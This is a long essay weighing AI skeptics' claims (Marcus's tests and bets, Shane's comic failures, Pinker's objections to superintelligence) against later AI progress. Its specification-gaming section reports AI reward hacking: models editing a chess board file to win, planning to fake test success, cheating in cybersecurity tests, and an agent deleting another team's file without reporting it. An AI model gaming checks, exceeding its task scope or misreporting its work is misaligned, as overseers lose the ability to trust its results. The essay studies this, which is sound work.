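Steps 2 to 4 are exact, need no training, and work equally well for a chain that opened yesterday. But if the neural part makes a mistake in step 1, such as dropping the word "not", the program will carry out the wrong request.

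Marcus counted several successful systems as hybrids already. AlphaGo, for instance, combined neural networks that evaluated positions with a program that searched through possible moves. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle solver with no neural network. It scored 13% on the public problems of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's original ARC puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per problem. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the hybrid scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, better than either system alone. Hybrids can therefore help, but Marcus and Davis made the stronger claim that AI needs them.

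### The tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published tests of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. He saw the model as a philosophical experiment in how far a learner could get through experience alone, because it had started with almost no built-in knowledge and had learned from 40 gigabytes of text.

Marcus said GPT-2's output was remarkably fluent and sometimes showed more knowledge than one might expect. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and gave "Italian" for Rome. But it gave "Creole" for Mykonos, a Greek island, and "English" for Hamburg. When Marcus described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave a total of five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates with one cookie each. Its accuracy on a trial version of a benchmark he was developing was about 20.6%.

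OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had said that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus disagreed, arguing that predicting that the next word is a number is different from keeping track of how many trophies are on the table. He concluded that learning from experience alone had received "every advantage in the world" and had failed, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

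Todd (2025), in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, reports that GPT-3 got most of the GPT-2 problems right. A new list of 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve followed, with the conclusion that more data gives better language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". GPT-4 got most of those right too. In February 2025 Marcus asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of all fifty states, and it left several out. Todd gave the same request to o1, which cost $20 a month, and it listed them all.

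In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI, somebody (usually Marcus) shows that it fails at trivial tasks, and the next version succeeds at them. Alexander bet a reader that later versions would also fix the flaws of the image generators of the time. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, doubted that each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders, because he thought vast training sets could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He also observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief.

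Marcus replied, as quoted in Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that models had become more likely to get any given example right but the underlying problem remained. He had a point, because a correct answer to a published example is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. The example may be in the next model's training data, and a fix can be very narrow. In 2018 Google Translate chose the wrong French verb for an electrician who "works on Sundays". By March 2019 it chose the right one, but Marcus and Davis found that it made the old mistake again if they left off the final period.

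But if every improvement is said to leave "the underlying problem" untouched, it is hard to say what would count against the claim. People now use language models to answer email and write legal briefs, with wording that no developer could have anticipated, and narrow repairs can't explain that. The GPT-2 tests described GPT-2 accurately, but Marcus drew the wrong lesson from them about what the same basic method could do with more training.

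Some of the later gains came from reinforcement learning rather than more text. Todd notes that reasoning models such as o1 are still language models, with a lot of this extra training to help them check their work. This partly supports those who said that predicting text would not be enough by itself. But the models improved through more learning, not through the built-in knowledge of space, time and causality that Marcus and Davis had recommended.

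### The bets

Marcus has been more willing than most critics to bet on his views. In 2022 Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) soon announced a larger offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too, and according to his *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, an investor named Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus would have won that bet, since the review *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast as mostly false, though it adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast difficult to judge.

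Marcus did find a taker in Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. They announced their terms on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage). Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the text;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up;
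- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who is not an expert;
- write Pulitzer-caliber books;
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays;
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries;
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

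If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking as a gamble. The list is also demanding, because three of the tasks call for prize-winning work and Brundage needs one of them even if AI does all the other seven. The first 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

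In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus looked back on 2025 and wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for that year had come true. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 either. This is a good record, but most of the forecasts were that some dramatic thing would not happen within a year or so. That makes it much weaker evidence on whether he was right in 2019 about what deep learning could eventually learn.

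In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The judges have not ruled on any of them, but AI looks close to succeeding at several. Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and 99% when different software connected it to the games. This is close to what the video-game task requires, although the games are simpler than commercial ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, but it needed about 112,000 steps, so it did not learn the game quickly.

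The mathematical task also looks within reach, since AI systems now produce long proofs that computers can check. Marcus and Brundage agreed on a test of 20 papers from different areas, and the AI has to get all 20 right. The Navier–Stokes result seems a plausible candidate for a Nobel-caliber discovery if the judges accept mathematics as science. Obituaries and legal briefs may be harder for Brundage, because a single invented fact is enough to fail.

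### Did the companies build the hybrid after all?

On one reading, scaled-up neural networks did what Marcus and Davis had said they could not. The leading language models can now explain why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, and they learned to do so through training alone, without being given a set of axioms about containers. On this reading, Marcus and Davis correctly saw what the systems of 2019 lacked, but were wrong that engineers would have to build it in.

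Marcus reads the same history as support for his own view. According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, Astra plays the games by writing compact symbolic notes to itself. In one game it recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of various mechanisms, and it worked out what each control did. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, often against great hostility, and he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see OpenAI's product build them. He could add that today's AI systems write and run programs, search databases and use proof checkers, all of which are symbolic tools. The McDonald's question works today much as it does in the five steps above.

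His 2020 definition of a hybrid was broad enough to allow this. It covered AlphaGo and even Google Search, which combined neural networks with a hand-organized database of facts. A language model that runs a program to subtract one list from another surely qualifies too. But so broad a definition gives researchers little guidance on what to build. *Rebooting AI* more specifically advised starting with frameworks for time, space and causality. The companies made their progress without following that advice, and a trained network determines which symbols Astra writes down.

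RoBERTa matched people on the Winograd schemas without any tools, and a model doesn't need to run a program to understand a story about a wallet. The book's chapter on reading was about these abilities, and for them the first interpretation is right. Tools matter much more when a task is long and every step has to be correct, as in arithmetic with large numbers, big databases or formal proofs. Marcus's point about variables and exact operations has held up well for those tasks.

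It is harder to tell whether the mathematical results of 2026 came from deep learning alone. In October OpenAI released a large batch of them from an unreleased model, and Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that it had disclosed almost nothing about the method. He wanted to know whether the model wrote each proof in one go, after which the proof checker Lean verified it, or whether the two went back and forth. The proofs are correct either way, but if the two went back and forth, Lean was part of the search and the system was a hybrid in a strong sense. Otherwise, a neural network found the proofs on its own. Marcus thought the work might be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean that would not help outside fields where computers can check the answers.

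### "AI we can trust"

The subtitle of *Rebooting AI* is *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. Marcus explained in 2020 that he had in mind a robust AI, which need not be superhuman but would apply what it knows to a wide range of problems as reliably as an ordinary adult. Without that reliability, he thought, nobody should trust AI in a home, on the road or in a hospital. He added that reliability alone is not enough, because a reliable machine could still have bad values.

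He and Davis therefore told InfoQ that, besides common sense, AI needed government regulation, an understanding of human values, and the sort of engineering that keeps bridges from falling down and toasters from catching fire. Such engineering means testing a system thoroughly before relying on it and adding redundancy so that one part's failure does not bring down the whole. They also expected common sense to make machines safer, a claim that has more to do with the fear of superintelligence than with reliability.

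By this standard the problem is still serious. In his review of 2025, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 had not solved hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact, and that agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had not proved reliable. Marcus is partisan, but the puzzle tests that Beger, Yi and Mitchell ran in 2026 point the same way. Even a model that had written a correct program for a rule could then contradict it, which people don't expect of an ordinary adult.

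Marcus and Davis were right to doubt that fluency would bring reliability. But further training has removed many errors without anyone having to write axioms, as seen in o1's answers to Marcus's own questions.

The complaint that deep learning is opaque still applies. Marcus noted in September that Astra seemed harder to monitor than earlier systems, and that OpenAI had told the public little about how it worked. Opacity matters less where a computer can check the result. The proof checker Lean, for example, will reject a faulty proof however convincing it looks. An obituary or a diagnosis can't be checked this way, so a person still has to look up the facts.

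## Comic machine failures and what they show about goals

Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* takes its title from a pickup line that a neural network wrote for her. Shane, an optics researcher, had been posting such output on her blog for years, and in the book she uses it to explain how AI works and why it goes wrong. An extract in Outlook Business' *The Weird World of AI* lists her five principles. She says AI is dangerous because it is "not smart enough" and has about the brainpower of a worm. In her account, it doesn't really understand the problem you want solved, but it will do exactly what you tell it to, or at least try, and it will take the path of least resistance.

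Shane describes two kinds of failure. In some cases the program isn't capable enough, as when one writes a recipe for chopped water. In others the program does exactly what it was told, but someone described the task badly, as when a robot reaches the finish line by toppling over. The two kinds of failure lead to very different expectations about what happens as AI improves.

### Systems that could not do the task

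Shane told Scientific American that her experiments began with absurd recipes by a neural network, which called for things like shredded bourbon and chopped water. Such a network is trained on a large collection of recipes and scored on how well it predicts the next letter from the letters before it. It then writes a recipe by predicting one letter after another. It can learn that "chopped" often comes before an ingredient and that water is an ingredient, but it has no other information about water.

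She told similar stories in a 2019 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*. Coders at a middle school collected the names of more than 1,600 ice cream flavors and worked with her to train a program on them. It generated names such as Pumpkin Trash Break and Strawberry Cream Disease. A program she trained on paint color names produced Turdly and Gray Pubic.

She also describes a captioning program that reported sheep in photographs of empty green fields, apparently because green fields in its training pictures so often had sheep in them. A review of the book in Chemistry World highlighted a program that reports giraffes where there are none. People who come across a giraffe almost always photograph it, so giraffes appear too often in the training data.

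The paint-name program imitated its list poorly. Shane said it had technically done what she asked, since she had only asked it to imitate the list's letter combinations, but that is too generous. A better imitator would have produced fewer names like Turdly, because paint companies don't use them. The recipe and sheep programs were also given a reasonable score to improve and did badly on it. Failures like these should become rarer as systems improve, and they have. Language models now write usable recipes, and their training still begins with predicting text.

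### Systems that did exactly what was scored

In one example from the talk, a program gets a collection of robot parts and the goal of moving a robot from point A to point B. It works by trial and error, and tends to stack the parts into a tower that falls over and lands at point B.

This story is much older than Shane's talk. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many like it from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures. In this kind of breeding, a computer generates many random designs, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, copies the best with small random changes, and then repeats the scoring and copying. Researchers had mostly shared their embarrassing results by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes.

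In one comic failure, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures in the 1990s, hoping they would crawl or run. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved to be tall and rigid and scored well by falling over, and some added a somersault to travel farther. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature finish falling before he began timing it.

Peter Krcah, who wanted creatures that jumped, also had to change his score. He first measured how high a creature's center of gravity got, and some creatures became tall towers that did not move. He then measured how high the creature's lowest block rose, and got tall creatures that tipped over so that their feet swung into the air.

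In another anecdote, a program for repairing faulty software had to fix a sorting routine and was scored on whether the routine's output was in order. It made the routine return an empty list every time, which counted as sorted because the list had no items to be out of order.

In all three cases the system got a high score without producing anything useful to the researcher, which is called specification gaming. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept the best-known list of examples, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, since 2018. She includes only behavior that is clearly a hack, "not just suboptimal solutions", which excludes errors like chopped water. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat, and to a student who copies another's homework to get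 a good grade. One of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. It was scored on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

Shane has many examples that would qualify. In Science Friday's *Weird Artificial Intelligence*, she describes a robot that was not supposed to touch the walls and learned to stay still. In the talk, she mentions an experiment in which the researcher David Ha let a program both design and control a robot's legs. Ha had to strictly limit the legs' size because otherwise the program made them so long that the robot barely had to walk to get past the obstacles.

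Some cases don't fit either description. Mitchell's network that looked for blurred backgrounds labeled its training photographs correctly, and so did two of Shane's examples, a skin-cancer detector that looked for rulers and a fish detector that looked for the fingers of the angler holding the fish. The scoring was sensible, but the training pictures did not show which feature mattered. The same thing can happen with actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run to the right. More varied training can fix this, but it would not help with the tower, which does get the best score.

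### Why both sides tell the same stories

Shane concludes in the talk that AI won't rebel against us. The danger, she says, is that "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do". This was supposed to be reassuring, or at least to turn people's attention from the *Terminator* films to real problems. But Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't rebel either. It causes a disaster by doing exactly what its makers asked. Like Russell, Shane also mentions social-media programs built to get clicks, and she says that one way they do this is by recommending conspiracy theories.

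Shane jokes that AI will hack the Matrix if you give it a chance, citing simulated creatures that exploit rounding errors to gain free energy. The discussion of *Specification gaming examples in AI* uses the same phrase for a program that learned to play a shooting game inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The program found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing at it.

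A skeptic notices how stupid the machine in these stories is. It doesn't understand what walking is, or that anyone wanted it to walk. A person who fears superintelligence notices that the machine found a better way to raise its score than its designers had thought of, and that their intentions had no influence on it because the score didn't include them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the skeptic and the worrier disagree about whether a more capable system would be more likely to do what its designers meant.

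The skeptic is right that falling towers are easy to notice and correct. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually treated such results as obstacles, fixed the bug and carried on. The stories are also a collection of the funniest cases, so they don't show how often this happens. And a simulated creature that falls over doesn't have a plan, which the argument about superintelligence requires. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong, with over 70 examples, but at that time she saw no convincing evidence that language models pursue goals.

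### What a better optimizer does with a bad score

Suppose a designer wants a robot that walks, and scores each design by how many meters its farthest part is from the starting line after ten seconds. A search program tries out designs and keeps the one with the highest score. The more powerful the program, the more designs it can try. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Search program | Best design it finds | Score | Meters walked | Gap |
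|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Short legs that shuffle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Better | Long legs that walk well | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Strong | An 8-meter tower that falls over | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Strongest | A 30-meter tower that falls over | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At first, a better search gives the designer a better robot, because the weaker programs never find the tower, which scores higher than walking. Someone who had seen only the first two rows would reasonably conclude that the score was fine and that more computing power would produce more walking. Once a program finds the tower, further improvement only makes the tower taller.

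Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms in general. A very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what its designer intended, where a poorer one would have found something closer. Describing the task correctly can therefore matter more as algorithms improve.

A skeptic can reply that if the designer limits the robot's height to one meter, a falling tower scores 1, walking wins again, and a stronger search is what the designer wants. So the gap need not grow, but it will if the search finds loopholes faster than people close them. Krcah's second try at measuring a jump shows that closing one loophole can open another.

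### From anecdotes to rates

Researchers can now measure how often this happens in systems that people use, and they usually call it reward hacking or cheating. The nonprofit Palisade Research told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. According to Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs. The later and more capable o3 tried in 88%, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces, and it never won fairly.

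The old tricks have also reappeared in programming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, reprints the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training. The model worked out that the tests only ran the main program and checked what it returned, so it planned to return success immediately whenever the input was empty. This is much like the sorting routine's empty list, except that the model described the trick and called it a hack. Shane's explanation that the machine doesn't understand what we want no longer explains such cases, because METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models could recognize that users would not want what they did.

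The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defines as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the scope of the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss some cheating.

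The broadest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, released in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety. It measures how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments several times. Gray Swan counts as cheating any tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. This definition is somewhat broader than specification gaming. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

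| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order means little, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

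These results suggest that such failures don't vanish as systems improve. Every model in the table is far more capable than anything Shane wrote about, and some of them cheat in more than half of their runs. But the results don't suggest that cheating must get worse as models become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models and cheats least, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so how a company trains its models probably matters a great deal, and some companies seem to be closing loopholes like the one in the robot example faster than others.

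A low cheating rate may also depend on the test conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Companies increasingly run agents in large teams, so a rate measured on one agent at a time may be much too low.

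Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because a more capable model can cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect. This weakens the skeptic's point that such failures are easy to notice and correct.

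Most of these failures still do little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a 2026 successor to the lists of anecdotes, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI program sorted the reports, which nobody has verified, and labeled 217 of them as reward hacking. It rated about four in five of all the incidents as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 121 as causing irreversible or critical harm.

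## The claim that superintelligence is incoherent or would be powerless

Mitchell, Marcus, Davis and Shane thought that AI was far below human intelligence. Pinker objected to comparing the two at all. In the Popular Science adaptation of his chapter, he called it nonsensical to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", because he did not think intelligence was something a machine could have more or less of. He added that even if a machine did qualify as superintelligent, it would be helpless unless people worked for it. If he is right on either point, there is little reason to ask what goals such a machine would have.

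### Gadgets

Pinker found the concept of AGI "barely coherent". He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each a piece of software, in a brain or a computer, for pursuing certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. A computer may have one for recognizing faces and one for simulating the climate, which no person can do, but none for charming a mate. Engineers can build better gadgets, but because different problems require different knowledge, Pinker sees no single quality that a more intelligent machine would have more of.

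Pinker made the argument more exact in an essay included in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He defined intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be smart if you want to win and stupid if you want to throw the game, or smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, replied that this confuses a strategy with the system that comes up with it. The same basketball player can work out how to play under both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher.

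Russell had already answered Pinker in their debate, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He agreed that there is no single scale of intelligence. He said chimpanzees can easily learn a 20-digit telephone number and people can't, so chimpanzees are ahead on at least one dimension. But he said they still don't have much of a chance against humans, and that this advantage wouldn't lead anyone to choose to be a chimpanzee.

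Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale either. If a machine and the best human experts are scored separately in a hundred fields, and the machine does far better in 98 of them, it is a superintelligence by this definition. There is no need to add up the scores or assume that one ingredient produced them all, so the machine could consist of a hundred gadgets.

Pinker's argument is a better reason to expect slow progress toward superintelligence than to call the idea incoherent. If intelligence has no single ingredient and every field needs its own gadget, engineers have to solve many separate problems, which may take a very long time.

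Mitchell also doubted that a machine could combine human flexibility with the speed and precision of a computer, which she thought people who fear superintelligence imagine it doing. She quoted Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which asks whether a thinking computer will be able to add fast and answers "perhaps not". Your neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but you can't load your grocery bill into them. A thinking program might likewise have no access to the arithmetic circuits it runs on.

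Hofstadter was right about this, at least for language models. Djbinder (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people mocked the leading models a few years ago because they could not multiply numbers consistently, even though the chips running them did trillions of multiplications a second. But a model can get around the problem by writing and running a short program, much as a person uses a calculator.

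### From the Go board to the world

Russell gave "superhuman" a more practical meaning by starting with Go, where nobody disputes that machines make better decisions than people. He asked which features of Go make this possible, and what would happen if researchers removed those features while keeping the quality of the decisions.

| | Go | The real world |
|---|---|---|
| What you can see | The whole board | A small part, so you have to infer the rest |
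| The rules | Known in advance | Mostly learned as you go along |
| Choices at each moment | A couple of hundred legal moves | About 600 muscles, each usable some ten times a second |
| Length | A couple of hundred moves | Plans lasting years, or trillions of muscle movements |

A system that could handle everything in the right-hand column would beat a general or a chief executive the way Go programs beat Go champions, having already prepared for whatever the person tried. Russell called this conceivable but "not necessarily" plausible, and said that it needed major breakthroughs. Researchers have since made progress on the second row. GPT-6 Astra does well at small games whose rules it has to discover.

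Pinker replied that a machine can learn hidden facts and unknown rules only by experiment, and that experiments can't run faster than the physical processes they test. Russell had said that the world is too complicated for engineers to test a powerful machine against everything that might happen. Pinker answered that the same complexity, including the chaotic reactions of people, would stop the machine from outsmarting everyone. That is a good answer to stories in which a machine foresees everything, but a machine needs only more foresight than its opponents to win a war or a market.

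### The sped-up Einstein

Aaronson admitted in June 2022 that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, and this AI would take less than four days. Aaronson then added a sped-up John von Neumann and a sped-up Jane Austen, all working with thousands of copies of themselves. People would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out the AIs' ideas. If the brain is a kind of computer, as Pinker also believes, such machines are possible in principle, and whether anyone can build them is an engineering question.

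Pinker first replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had resisted quantum mechanics, and he proposed a world government as the way to avoid nuclear war. Pinker argued that few people would consider a machine superintelligent because it could produce such advice in seconds.

Pinker also argued that finding a correct theory depends on knowing where to look, and that speed helps little because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a machine that searches a thousand times faster can only reach theories about ten units more complex, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Aaronson called Pinker's argument a "switcheroo" because his own example had already given the machine Einstein's talent for knowing where to look, and only then increased its speed.

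In the comments, Ernest Davis disagreed. He suggested that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms would produce thousands of mediocre papers. He accepted that a sped-up Einstein might have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but said there was no way to know how much more would have followed. That is fair, though such a week would be remarkable enough. Another reader, Mateus Araújo, pointed out that the physics Einstein used to build special relativity was available by 1862. A fast enough thinker could therefore have found the theory 43 years earlier without any new experiment.

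Aaronson and Pinker continued their debate in July, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker had long defended *g*, a statistical factor that reflects how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin asked why it would not make sense to extend such a measure beyond the human range. Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people and does not explain how thinking works, just as a magazine's overall rating of cars does not explain how engines work. Since the 1970s, simple programs had beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as remembering strings of digits, without bringing anyone closer to a cure for cancer. He was right about that, but neither the chimpanzee example nor the Einstein example relies on *g*.

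Pinker then compared superintelligence with the powers of Superman. Anyone can list those powers and would recognize a man who had them. But he argued that flight and X-ray vision do not come from one advanced physiology, and that engineers who want machines with these abilities have to develop each technology separately. Aaronson replied that if we would recognize a superintelligence, the idea is coherent, and the only question is whether one can exist. He saw no reason to think the human brain is near the physical limit, since it has to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy and be carried around.

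Aaronson's best argument was an analogy with computers. If someone had told a 19th-century skeptic about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, ordering food and doing difficult calculations, the skeptic could reasonably have asked why one device would have such different abilities. Such devices now exist because a general-purpose computer can run any program.

Pinker's best answer was economic. He asked what reason anyone had to duplicate a whole human being. He pointed to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people predicted in the 1960s, which are physically possible but would be very hard to make and hardly worth having. Driving had also turned out to be far harder to automate than he had expected, and the progress came from engineers working on driving, not from a machine with a high IQ.

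By then the dispute had shifted from whether superintelligence made sense to whether it was practical and profitable. In a comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), Aaronson said that he himself had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution" and had once thought it absurd to expect human-level AI to emerge from computing power.

### Superhuman at mathematics

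The phrase "exceeds human level" now has a plain meaning in mathematics. djbinder describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at solving open problems, and reports that AI, or people with heavy help from it, solved dozens of them within a few months. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI has also done important work without a human partner. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) already counted an AI result on the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points, as a significant autonomous contribution.

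Mathematics is a very broad field, though Pinker could still call it just one more gadget, like chess. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of the subject, out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most did not come from finding a single exception to a rule.

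The model also applied ideas from one area to another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding his favorite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from a different field, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". By general ability, people usually mean seeing that a method from one area will work in another, and this is hard to describe as a collection of separate gadgets.

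Models of the same general kind also write software and legal briefs. Pinker had asked in 2022 who would care whether the best driver was also a good babysitter, but companies found it worthwhile to build one model for nearly all work done on a computer. The gadget picture still partly fits, because these models are of little use for babysitting and are much better at some computer tasks than at others. Much depends on what their developers could train them to do.

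One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, computers almost certainly can't do even slightly better than a known approximate method efficiently. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving it for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impressions, which were that the proof used a "completely new bizarre code" and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. The day after the release, people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. This is close to what Aaronson had imagined in 2022, with people left to make sense of what the machines had produced. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though.

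### Foom and the speed of experiments

Faster thinking could most easily speed up progress in mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory. But Pinker held that knowledge in general comes from "formulating explanations and testing them against reality", not from running an algorithm faster and faster. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he added that an intelligent system has to learn at the pace at which events unfold in the physical world. He told Aaronson that clinical trials and particle accelerators would still take time, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold".

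This is Pinker's strongest argument. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that a machine does the thinking a thousand times faster but can't hurry the experiments:

| Days of thinking | Days of experiments | Days with the machine | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50.05 | 2 times |
| 90 | 10 | 10.09 | 10 times |
| 99 | 1 | 1.1 | 91 times |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1,000 times |

Mathematics belongs in the bottom row. A drug trial would do worse than the top row, because most of the time is spent waiting to see how patients fare. But the table's figures hold only if the machine needs as many experiments as people do. A better scientist can often learn the same thing from fewer experiments, and Pinker himself said that strokes of genius speed up discovery.

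The fear of foom depends on how this works out in AI research, where most experiments consist of training and testing models on expensive computers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments for eight open-ended research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. AI has therefore begun to shrink the second column of the table as well as the first.

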